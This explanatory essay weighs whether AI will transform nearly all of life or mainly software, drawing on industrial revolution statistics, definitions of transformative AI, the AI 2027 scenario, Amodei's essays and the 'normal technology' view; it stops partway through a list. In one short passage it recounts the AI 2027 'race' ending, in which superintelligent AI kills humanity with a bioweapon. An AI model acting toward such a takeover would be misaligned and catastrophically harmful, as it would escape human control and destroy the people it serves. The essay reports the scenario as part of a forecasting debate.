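# Will AI transform all of human life or mainly software? The debate over the limits of AI's impact

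## What is in dispute, and how large the industrial revolution was

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of computing methods that let machines do things for which people use intelligence. Since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, most argument about AI has concerned large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text how to produce more of it, including computer code. They have changed programming more visibly than any other trade. Many programmers now give whole tasks to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself using tools such as a browser or a code editor. To fix a bug, an agent might find the right file, change a few lines, run the tests and try again if they fail.

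People who agree about AI's effect on programming disagree about how much else it will change. Some think AI will change nearly every part of life, including how people earn a living, treat illness, govern themselves and spend their free time. Others think it will mainly change software and similar digital work, while nursing, construction, politics and friendship will go on much as before or change for other reasons.

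Both claims combine three questions: how many parts of life AI changes (scope), how much it changes each of them (depth), and how fast (speed). A person can accept one and deny another. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) mentions two older technologies that show how scope and depth can differ. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, had wide scope but little depth. It spread to almost every desk and would be very hard to displace, yet it did little to alter what people wrote. Nuclear weapons had great depth in a narrow scope, since they permanently changed relations between great powers but had little effect on most other trades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", accept that its effects could match those of the industrial revolution but expect them to take decades. It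 is equally coherent to think that AI will remake programming within a few years and then meet obstacles in hospitals and on building sites that skill at coding does not remove.

### Definitions of transformative AI

The usual name for AI with very large effects is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term to explain the priorities of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. His rough definition covers any AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits any one of three descriptions:

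- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or earned more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A task is one unit of work within a job. A nurse's tasks, for example, include drawing blood, writing notes and calming a frightened patient. Economists model automation as machines taking over such tasks one by one.

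People could judge whether AI had met the rough definition only in hindsight, probably decades later. The detailed definition, about jobs and wages, concerns what AI is able to do, so researchers could in principle test any new system against it. But AI could meet it while people went on doing most of those jobs, because of law, habit or the cost of reorganising a firm. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, though he said neither strictly implies the other. Much of the present dispute is about whether AI could meet the detailed definition without meeting the rough one.

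His definition also covers AI with narrow abilities and wide effects. A system that was good at little besides research could qualify if the research set off a burst of new technology. So even if AI is only good at digital work, it does not follow that AI will change only digital work. A defender of the software view also has to argue that the effects will not spread very far into the rest of life.

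*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, used a blunter criterion: AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. Replacement that has already happened would be evidence of this, but measuring it requires a base year. Shaw-Taylor (2024) estimates in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* that 78 per cent of men in England and Wales worked on the land in 1381 and 11 per cent in 1911. Most men had left the typical work of the Middle Ages and found other work. Whether that counts as replacing half of useful work depends on which year's list of useful work one uses. Karnofsky avoids the problem by fixing the list at 2016.

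Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative change instead of setting a single threshold, and leave open how long such change would take. In their account, no motivated group could practically reverse change at any of these levels. The changes vary in breadth and extremity, which correspond to scope and depth.

| Level | Historical parallel | What would count as evidence |
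|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Nuclear weapons | Practically irreversible change in one domain, such as war or education |
| Transformative | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Such change in most important aspects of life, with a rise in productivity across the economy |
| Radically transformative | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | All of that, plus a radical shift in the measures of human progress and well-being |

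On this scale, the software view puts AI at the narrow level, and the most sweeping view puts it at the radical one. Many people who say that AI will "transform everything" probably have electricity in mind. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition of the term misunderstood it, perhaps because "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar and usually means something much smaller. Economists have since adopted the term, as in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), a volume for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation.

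Electricity is the standard example of what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts such technologies with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive. By 2026 the case for putting AI in this class was fairly strong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI appears to have all three characteristics, although they find its effect on overall American productivity small so far. That puts AI in the same class as steam and electricity, but does not show how large its effect will be.

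### The industrial revolution in figures

People who compare AI to the industrial revolution seldom say how large the industrial revolution was, though the comparison depends on it. The research project AI Impacts makes a similar complaint in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* and suggests that clarity about the event would sharpen thinking about AI. "Industrial revolution" can refer to the changes in Britain between about 1760 and 1830, which were rather modest by most economic measures. It can also refer to the enormous shift to sustained growth that began there and has since reached most of the world.

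Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* charts the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world income per person. The statistics site Our World in Data covers life expectancy in *Twice as long* (2018) and *Life expectancy*, and child mortality in *Mortality in the past* (2019). *The Nineteenth-Century Urbanization Transition in the First World* has figures on city living for 1800 and 1900, and Davenport's *The first urban society* (2024) gives the date when half of humanity had become urban.

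| World measure | Around 1800 | On the way | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (1990 international dollars) | Within the 90–200 range of all earlier history | 300 in 1850; 679 in 1900 | 6,539 in 2000 |
| Life expectancy at birth | Under 30 years | 32 years in 1900 | 73 years in 2023 |
| Children who die before about 15 | About half | A quarter in 1950 | About 4% |
| People living in towns and cities | 6.6% | 12% in 1900 | Half in 2007 |

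These numbers are rough. DeLong's series implies that income per person has grown more than thirtyfold since 1800, while *The Great Enrichment* gives a factor of 15 or 20 since the eighteenth century. Either increase is far larger than any before it. Muehlhauser estimates that average life expectancy changed by perhaps five years over the whole pre-industrial period, and then rose about 36 years by 2000.

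Most of that gain came late. By 1900, some 130 years after James Watt patented an improved steam engine, the average newborn in the world could expect to live only a few years longer than in 1800. Life expectancy rose first in the countries that industrialised first, and by 1950 it was 72 years in Norway and 26 in Mali. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the industrial revolution caused all this, but he thinks the assumption may well be wrong, a caution that people who use the yardstick tend to omit. The steam engine did not lead in any simple way to vaccines and clean water. Anyone who expects AI to match these figures is therefore expecting it to match the effects of two centuries of medicine, sanitation and politics as well as machinery.

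Britain's shift away from farming began long before the factories. Shaw-Taylor, who used wills, probate inventories and baptism registers, puts the share of men working in farming in England and Wales at 64 per cent in 1601, 47 per cent in 1701 and 43 per cent in 1761. The share was still about 42 per cent in 1813–20, then fell to 28 per cent in 1851 and 11 per cent in 1911. Town life spread faster. According to Davenport, more than half of Britons lived in towns or cities by 1851, which made Britain the first society to reach that point, a century and a half before the world as a whole.

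Energy use changed most of all. Under the Tudors, people and draught animals supplied roughly half of the energy England consumed, according to a column on the economics website VoxEU. According to *The Path to Sustained Growth* (2016), English coal output by the middle of the nineteenth century was 20 times its 1700 level and 270 times its level in the 1560s. Population grew from 3.04 million in 1561 to 16.73 million in 1851, so coal output per head rose about fiftyfold.

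### Why British growth was slow at first

British output grew gradually during the industrial revolution, despite the famous inventions. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, found that the economy grew by 0.85 per cent a year in 1760–80, 1.48 per cent in 1780–1800 and 1.62 per cent in 1800–30. Much of that growth came from a rising population. Output per worker was only 15.9 per cent higher in 1820 than in 1770, by the estimates in Crafts (2020), *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*.

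Economists separate growth that comes from more workers and machines from growth that comes from better methods. They call the second part total factor productivity: growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. The calculation weights each input by its cost share, the fraction of all spending that goes to it. For 1800–30 Crafts gives capital a share of 0.40 and labour 0.60. Capital grew by 1.59 per cent a year and hours worked by 1.33 per cent, so the sum runs:

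1.62 − (0.40 × 1.59) − (0.60 × 1.33) ≈ 0.19 per cent a year

Better methods of every kind, including steam and spinning machines, added only that 0.19 to British growth in those decades. Antràs and Voth (2000), in *Productivity Growth during the English Industrial Revolution*, used wages, rents and profits instead of quantities and got a figure close to zero for 1770–1800. The exact numbers vary with the estimation method, but none of these estimates shows a sudden leap.

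Cost shares also explain why steam added so little to growth at first. In 1830 income from steam engines as capital was 0.4 per cent of national income, so even a large improvement in engines could barely raise total output. (For the same reason, software's share of output matters a great deal in the argument over AI.) Crafts attributes 0.02 percentage points of yearly growth in output per worker to steam in 1800–30 and 0.41 points in 1850–70. The early engines burned too much coal to be profitable in most uses, and industry did not generally move to high-pressure engines until the second half of the nineteenth century. Steam had its greatest effect on British productivity nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent.

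The industrial revolution was exceptional because improvement continued and led to further invention, whereas earlier bursts of invention had faded. British total factor productivity grew by 1.34 per cent a year in 1856–73 and by 2.44 per cent in 1950–73, more than twelve times the rate of 1800–30. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) describes a gradual acceleration rather than the "take-off" of older accounts.

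This history supports each side less than that side tends to claim. A small effect on productivity in 2026 cannot show that AI's impact will stay small, because an observer in 1800 would have measured almost no effect from steam. But a technology whose impact was going to stay small would also show little effect this early. People who expect AI to match the industrial revolution within ten or twenty years are predicting a pace that the industrial revolution itself never reached, since its first decades were slow even in Britain, where it started.

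### What output statistics leave out

The broader claim about AI concerns human experience, which economic output measures imperfectly. Gross domestic product, the usual measure of output, adds up goods and services mostly at the prices people pay for them. It leaves out unpaid care among relatives. It also doesn't count children's survival, although the fall in child mortality from about half to 4 per cent may have changed family life more than any rise in income did. Muehlhauser looked for long-run measures of trust, companionship and how people felt about their lives, and found none he could use. Nobody can therefore say how far the industrial revolution changed those things, or use that change as a benchmark for AI.

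National averages also obscure what happened to particular groups of workers. By Crafts's estimates, labour's share of British national income changed little between 1800 and 1860, but handloom weaving collapsed in the same period. Machines took over spinning first, which made yarn cheap and weavers scarce, and by 1805 a weaver earned 276 old pence a week. Then the power loom took over weaving too, and by 1830 the wage had fallen to 75 pence, the same as in 1770. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

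Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make a similar point about AI. They treat a general rise in productivity as one sign of transformation, but say it is an oversimplification to expect no other effects, because changes to politics, power and daily life are at least as important to prepare for. Anyone who argues that AI will mainly transform software has to account for those changes too, since AI could change how people argue, date or grieve while barely affecting the growth figures.

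The debate has three positions, which differ on how much AI will change and how quickly. Some people expect AI to remake everything soon. Others expect equally broad change but think it will be slow. A third group expects the largest effects to stay in software, and shares many of the second group's doubts about pace.

| Position | Scope | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will remake nearly everything | Nearly every part of life, including science and physical work | Years, or a decade or two at most |
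| AI will transform life slowly | Nearly every part of life in the end | Decades, as firms, laws and habits adjust |
| The largest effects will stay in software | Software and similar digital work, with smaller changes elsewhere | Fast in software, slow or slight outside it |

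## The case that AI will remake nearly everything

People who expect AI to remake nearly everything usually start from the fact that AI has become very good at programming, as do people who expect its effects to stay in software. The first group argues that because AI is itself software, an AI that can program may be able to improve AI, and better AI may then learn to do everything else. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes that people might soon build an AI able to develop its own successor, which would "utterly transform the economy and the broader world". In this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

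### From programming to everything else

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI can do nearly all the work of programming.
2. Research on AI consists mostly of programming and of experiments that run on computers, so AI that can program will soon be able to do most of that research.
3. Once AI does the research, AI improves faster, until it outdoes human experts at almost any mental work.
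4. AI with such general ability can design robots, speed up the other sciences, and help people change or get around the institutions that slow things down.
5. Therefore no part of life stays out of its reach.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that AI will transform programming. In January 2026 AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That figure covers one company that is unusually keen on AI, and writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Somebody still has to decide what to build and judge whether the result is good.

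The claim about AI research is plausible because the work doesn't require a wet laboratory or patients. Researchers think of a better way to train a model, write the code, try it on a small scale, read the results and decide what to try next. They still need a great many chips and what people in the field call research taste, which is good judgement about which experiments are worth running.

The argument depends most on the step from faster AI research to general ability. Someone could accept everything before that step and still think AI will mainly change software, because AI that is superb at AI research might produce AI that is even better at programming but not much better at running a school. Tadepalli (2026) makes this point against recent forecasts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. People who expect slow progress tend to dispute the step to general ability. They think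 AI will need data from other fields, which will take time to collect however good the researchers are, so evidence that AI research is speeding up does not answer them. In favor of the step, the language models that write code also draft contracts and discuss medicine, and nobody had to build a separate model for each.

The premise about robots, science and institutions is the least precise of the four because it covers everything from factory machinery to planning law. AI might succeed in some of these areas and fail in others.

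Each uncertain premise also makes a long argument less likely to hold. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The probability that AI will transform everything could be higher, because AI could also spread by taking over one ordinary job after another.

### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

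The best-known version of the argument is a story. In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how the next few years might go and predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the industrial revolution. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

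The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 AI agents can order a burrito but often bungle their work, while less visible coding agents begin to change programming. OpenBrain then builds the world's largest data centres, for a model trained with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI then passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best humans at almost everything, by early 2028.

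The story has two endings, "slowdown" and "race". In the race ending, the United States uses superintelligent AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots, and the AI eventually kills humanity with a bioweapon. So people can expect AI to remake everything without looking forward to it.

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave such AI even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. The medians were later because such AI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it.

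The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure raised to about 75 per cent in July. Kokotajlo had by then moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

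On 10 November 2026 the dates moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave forecasts for two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development down. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.
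- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The authors give it a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028.

The change came mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. From this estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months sooner than in the scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would be developed.

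| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
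| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement in this table is less impressive than it looks, because most of the rows rely on a few months of evidence about one company. The project's own model had also failed to predict that evidence. Even its most aggressive version, less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4 per cent. The project team looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. A surprise that large is a good reason to expect AI sooner, and also a reason to trust the model's next set of dates less.

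Anyone who puts both milestones in or near the same year is assuming that the step from AI research to general ability will take only months. Tadepalli thinks the new evidence does not address that step. Both milestones also concern mental work, so reaching them would not settle what happens to farms, hospitals and governments.

### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a fuller account of how general ability might change the physical and social world. Amodei sets aside when very capable AI will arrive and considers the first five to ten years after it does. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use anything a person working remotely can use, and work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies can run at once, at ten to a hundred times human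 speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and existing robots or tell people what to do. Amodei kept the same definition in a follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026.

He rejects the idea that such AI would transform the world in days, and also the idea that it would add very little. Economists study how much an extra worker or machine adds when something else is scarce, and Amodei proposes to study intelligence in the same way. Extra pilots do not help an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five things that could hold intelligence back:

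- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and even very powerful AI would do only slightly better.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments can stop or delay a technology that works, as happened with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
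- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

With these limits in mind, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He bases the figure on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent is holding biology back, a data centre full of talented AIs could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

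This reasoning has gaps. Amodei says that some discoveries came late because other scientists would not support promising work, but it is not obvious that greater intelligence would persuade a grant committee. He also notes that successful projects often began as scrappy afterthoughts, but without a count of the scrappy projects that failed, it is hard to tell what this shows.

Amodei explains why he expects a tenfold speed-up and not a hundredfold one. If a treatment needs eight rounds of three-month animal experiments, each designed using the results of the last, the work takes two years even if every idea is brilliant. Millions of AI copies could run thousands of such projects in parallel, so many treatments might arrive after two years, but none sooner. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only huge studies can detect the benefit.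 By contrast, regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID, which worked well, in nine months.

He infers from this that medicine might, among other things, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years in that time. He calls the longer lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. But much of that gain came from preventing child deaths, which are now so rare that preventing more would add little. Another doubling would require slowing ageing, which nobody has yet managed in people. Amodei acknowledges that this would take different methods, and the old trend is weak evidence that they will work.

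His tenfold estimate also applies only to biology and neuroscience. He singles out biomedicine because people generally use a drug once it exists, which is not true of every technology. One therefore cannot simply apply the estimate to housing or schools. Amodei argues that the limits generally loosen over time as AI finds ways around them. For example, it might develop a cell test to replace a slow animal test, or help improve the clinical trial system.

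Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* takes this idea furthest, although its author considers predictions of massive change within a few years unrealistic. When earlier machines took over a job, people moved to work that no machine could yet do. If AI can learn the new work faster than people can retrain, there may be no work left for them to move to. The author expects law, politics and bad incentives to slow AI "for a while", but imagines how it might escape them on Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, where there are no planning permits to obtain or jobs to protect. In this scenario, a company or country lands ten thousand robots there in 2055. The robots double their number every year for ten years, then every six months for another ten, reaching ten trillion by 2075.

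The example assumes the hardest part, that robots can copy themselves and all their equipment far from any supplier. Its useful point is that a rule that slows AI in one place need not slow it everywhere. But a robot economy on an asteroid would not by itself change how hospitals on Earth treat patients, and much of this debate is about places like hospitals.

### A route through ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also expect AI to transform the economy, with growth perhaps ten or more times faster than today's, but they think Amodei and others are wrong about how this will happen. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that most of the change will come from AI doing ordinary jobs, and that this will matter more than automated research at every stage.

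They start with how much growth research and development (R&D) has produced so far. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. US government statisticians attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to privately funded R&D. Public R&D seems to have added about as much, so together they account for 0.4 points, or roughly 20 per cent of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from practice, better management and the spread of know-how.

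Erdil and Barnett estimate that labour contributes far more to output than R&D does. The labour elasticity of output is around 0.6 in the United States, meaning that 10 per cent more labour would yield roughly 6 per cent more output. They put the elasticity for R&D at about a fifth of that. Even if R&D were behind all growth in total factor productivity, an assumption they consider unsupported, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in R&D. They reason that AI would produce the most value by automating whatever the economy spends most on.

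These figures describe small changes to the present economy, whereas AI might multiply research effort many times over. The accounts also attribute much of a new machine's contribution to the capital firms spent on it, although no firm could have bought the machine before somebody invented it. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they claim the same technology would add more elsewhere.

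They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from an American survey of occupations and judged whether each could be done with abstract reasoning alone, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Only six could, including writing articles, applying for grants and advising doctors. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug dosages, was among the six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. The labels are their own guesses, and some are debatable. For instance, they count teaching students as pure reasoning, but not planning a study. Still, it is hard to deny that medical scientists do a lot of manual work.

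If researchers need such a wide range of skills, AI able to replace them could already have replaced many other workers. Erdil and Barnett therefore predicted that AI would take over a large share of conventional jobs, in disruptive waves that everyone would notice, before it fully took over research. They also doubted that AI research could accelerate itself for long unless more chips were manufactured.

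Critics replied that AI research is a special case, because it requires no tissue samples. They gave several reasons why companies would automate it early:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the first capable AI is expensive to run.
- Research rewards the best idea and forgives many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time.
- Regulators pay little attention to AI research, and AI companies know the work from the inside and own records of how their staff do it.

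Another objection was that contribution to output may be the wrong measure. A government competing with a rival might care more about automated research on chips, weapons and hacking than about a larger economy, and would put its effort into that research first. A cure for cancer would also be worth much more to people than its effect on output. Barnett answered that the article had compared only what each kind of automation would add to output. He argued that technological progress may matter enormously, but that it depends on infrastructure, tools and many kinds of labour as well as researchers.

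By late 2026 events look more like the order that Erdil and Barnett argued against, with AI making more progress in research that needs no laboratory than in replacing shop assistants and estate agents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports no large effects on national output or employment as of October, and puts the share of work tasks done with AI at 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025. There have been no waves of displaced workers on the scale Erdil and Barnett described. But AI took over most of the programming at a leading AI company, and in September OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar reward.

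Their forecast has not failed outright, because it was about the full automation of research, and nobody has fully automated even AI research. They will have been right about the order if AI puts many people out of work in 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher arrives only afterwards. If the researcher arrives first, while the economy otherwise looks normal, they will have been wrong about AI research but may still be right about medicine.

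### Whose forecasts have held up

Todd also compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

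| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
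| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on national output and employment | None that are large by now (most forecasters) | None that are large |

Forecasters underestimated AI progress most in mathematics and programming. They slightly underestimated the use of AI at work, and most were right about output and employment. The results so far therefore support people who expected AI's capabilities to improve quickly, but not those who expected the economy to change equally fast. Revenue is an intermediate case. It exceeded the superforecasters' predictions, but Todd now thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

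AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering tally of some of the most prominent public predictions. Of the five that had come due by 15 August, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The two tallies conflict less than they seem to, because AI Forecast Ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its date, while Todd also considers how late it came true. Amodei's prediction missed its deadline, but within a month of that date AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming at his own company. The oldest miss is about a profession rather than a capability. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expected AI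 to replace radiologists, but they are still at work years after the date he gave.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found a similar split between technical and political forecasts. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years up to 2026, and its technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that reason in written notes to themselves and, later, AI agents. Its political and cultural predictions mostly failed, including a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological camps. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, are roughly on track so far. But it also predicted that China would bring its AI companies and their computing power under central control by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

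## The case for a transformation that takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton University, think a better AI model changes the economy only after a long series of slow steps. They would therefore expect forecasters to predict AI's abilities more accurately than its social effects. They set out their view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and have defended it in several pieces since.

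Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. In the long run, the two expect AI to automate most mental tasks, much as machines took over most heavy physical work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word for a view that has AI replacing people in much of human life within a few decades. That is a reasonable objection to the title, but it does not affect their claim about the pace of change.

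### Four stages between a model and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on research on how earlier inventions spread. In the latest version of their account, AI affects society in four stages, each with its own obstacles.

| Stage | What happens | Example from software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make models more capable | Language models that can write code | The cost of computing; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
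| Products | Companies turn a capability into something people can use | Coding agents | Errors and gaps that appear only in real use |
| Early adoption | People try the products and change their habits | Programmers learning to supervise agents | The time it takes to learn what works |
| Adaptation | Firms, professions and laws reorganise | Perhaps software built for a single person or team | The need for many people and institutions to change together |

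Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in programming. He guesses that if agents could write enormous programs without many bugs, it would make less sense for billions of people to share one product. Companies might then make their own software, and software companies might matter less. Someone has to work out whether that idea is right before an industry can reorganise around it.

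Faster progress in the laboratory speeds up only the first stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that they would expect gradual effects even if capabilities kept improving rapidly. AI's recent success in mathematics is therefore not direct evidence against their view, nor would a disappointing new model support it.

Their best example of trouble at the product stage is a tool that Epic, the medical records software company, built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

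Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers also have to learn slowly. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because engineers could not safely put a car through millions of crashes and had to show that each version worked on the road before using it more widely. Office work has a milder form of the same problem. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

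### Why factories waited 40 years for electricity to pay

A factory in the age of steam had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts, gears and shafts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. They gained little, because the machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work.

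Electricity let factory owners send power wherever they wanted. Once they understood this advantage, they could lay out the floor in the order of production, which led to the assembly line. This required new buildings and new ways of hiring, training and managing, since workers now had more autonomy. Firms had to find out by trial and error what worked. The economic historian Paul David found that the gains hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station.

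Narayanan compares the owners' first attempt to the hope that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for human workers. If the comparison holds, a firm that gives each employee's tasks to an agent and changes nothing else will see disappointing results, and the large gains will go to firms organized in ways nobody has worked out yet.

The electrification of factories suggests that firms have to reorganise before they benefit from AI, but the 40 years it took are a weaker guide to how long AI will take. They include the time spent building power stations and running cables to factories, whereas AI reaches offices through computers and networks that are already there. A new factory also costs far more than reorganising office work. So one might accept that firms have to reorganise first and still expect them to need ten years instead of 40. But hospitals, courts and schools may take longer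 than factories did, because competitors rarely drive them out of business.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Programming is the obvious place to test the theory, since AI is most capable there and few regulations stand in the way. In June 2026, in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor divided the work of a software engineer into three layers:

- **Decide:** find out what customers need, choose what to build, and specify it.
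- **Execute:** design the program, write the code and fix it.
- **Deliver:** test the result, fit it into other systems, maintain it, and answer for it if it fails.

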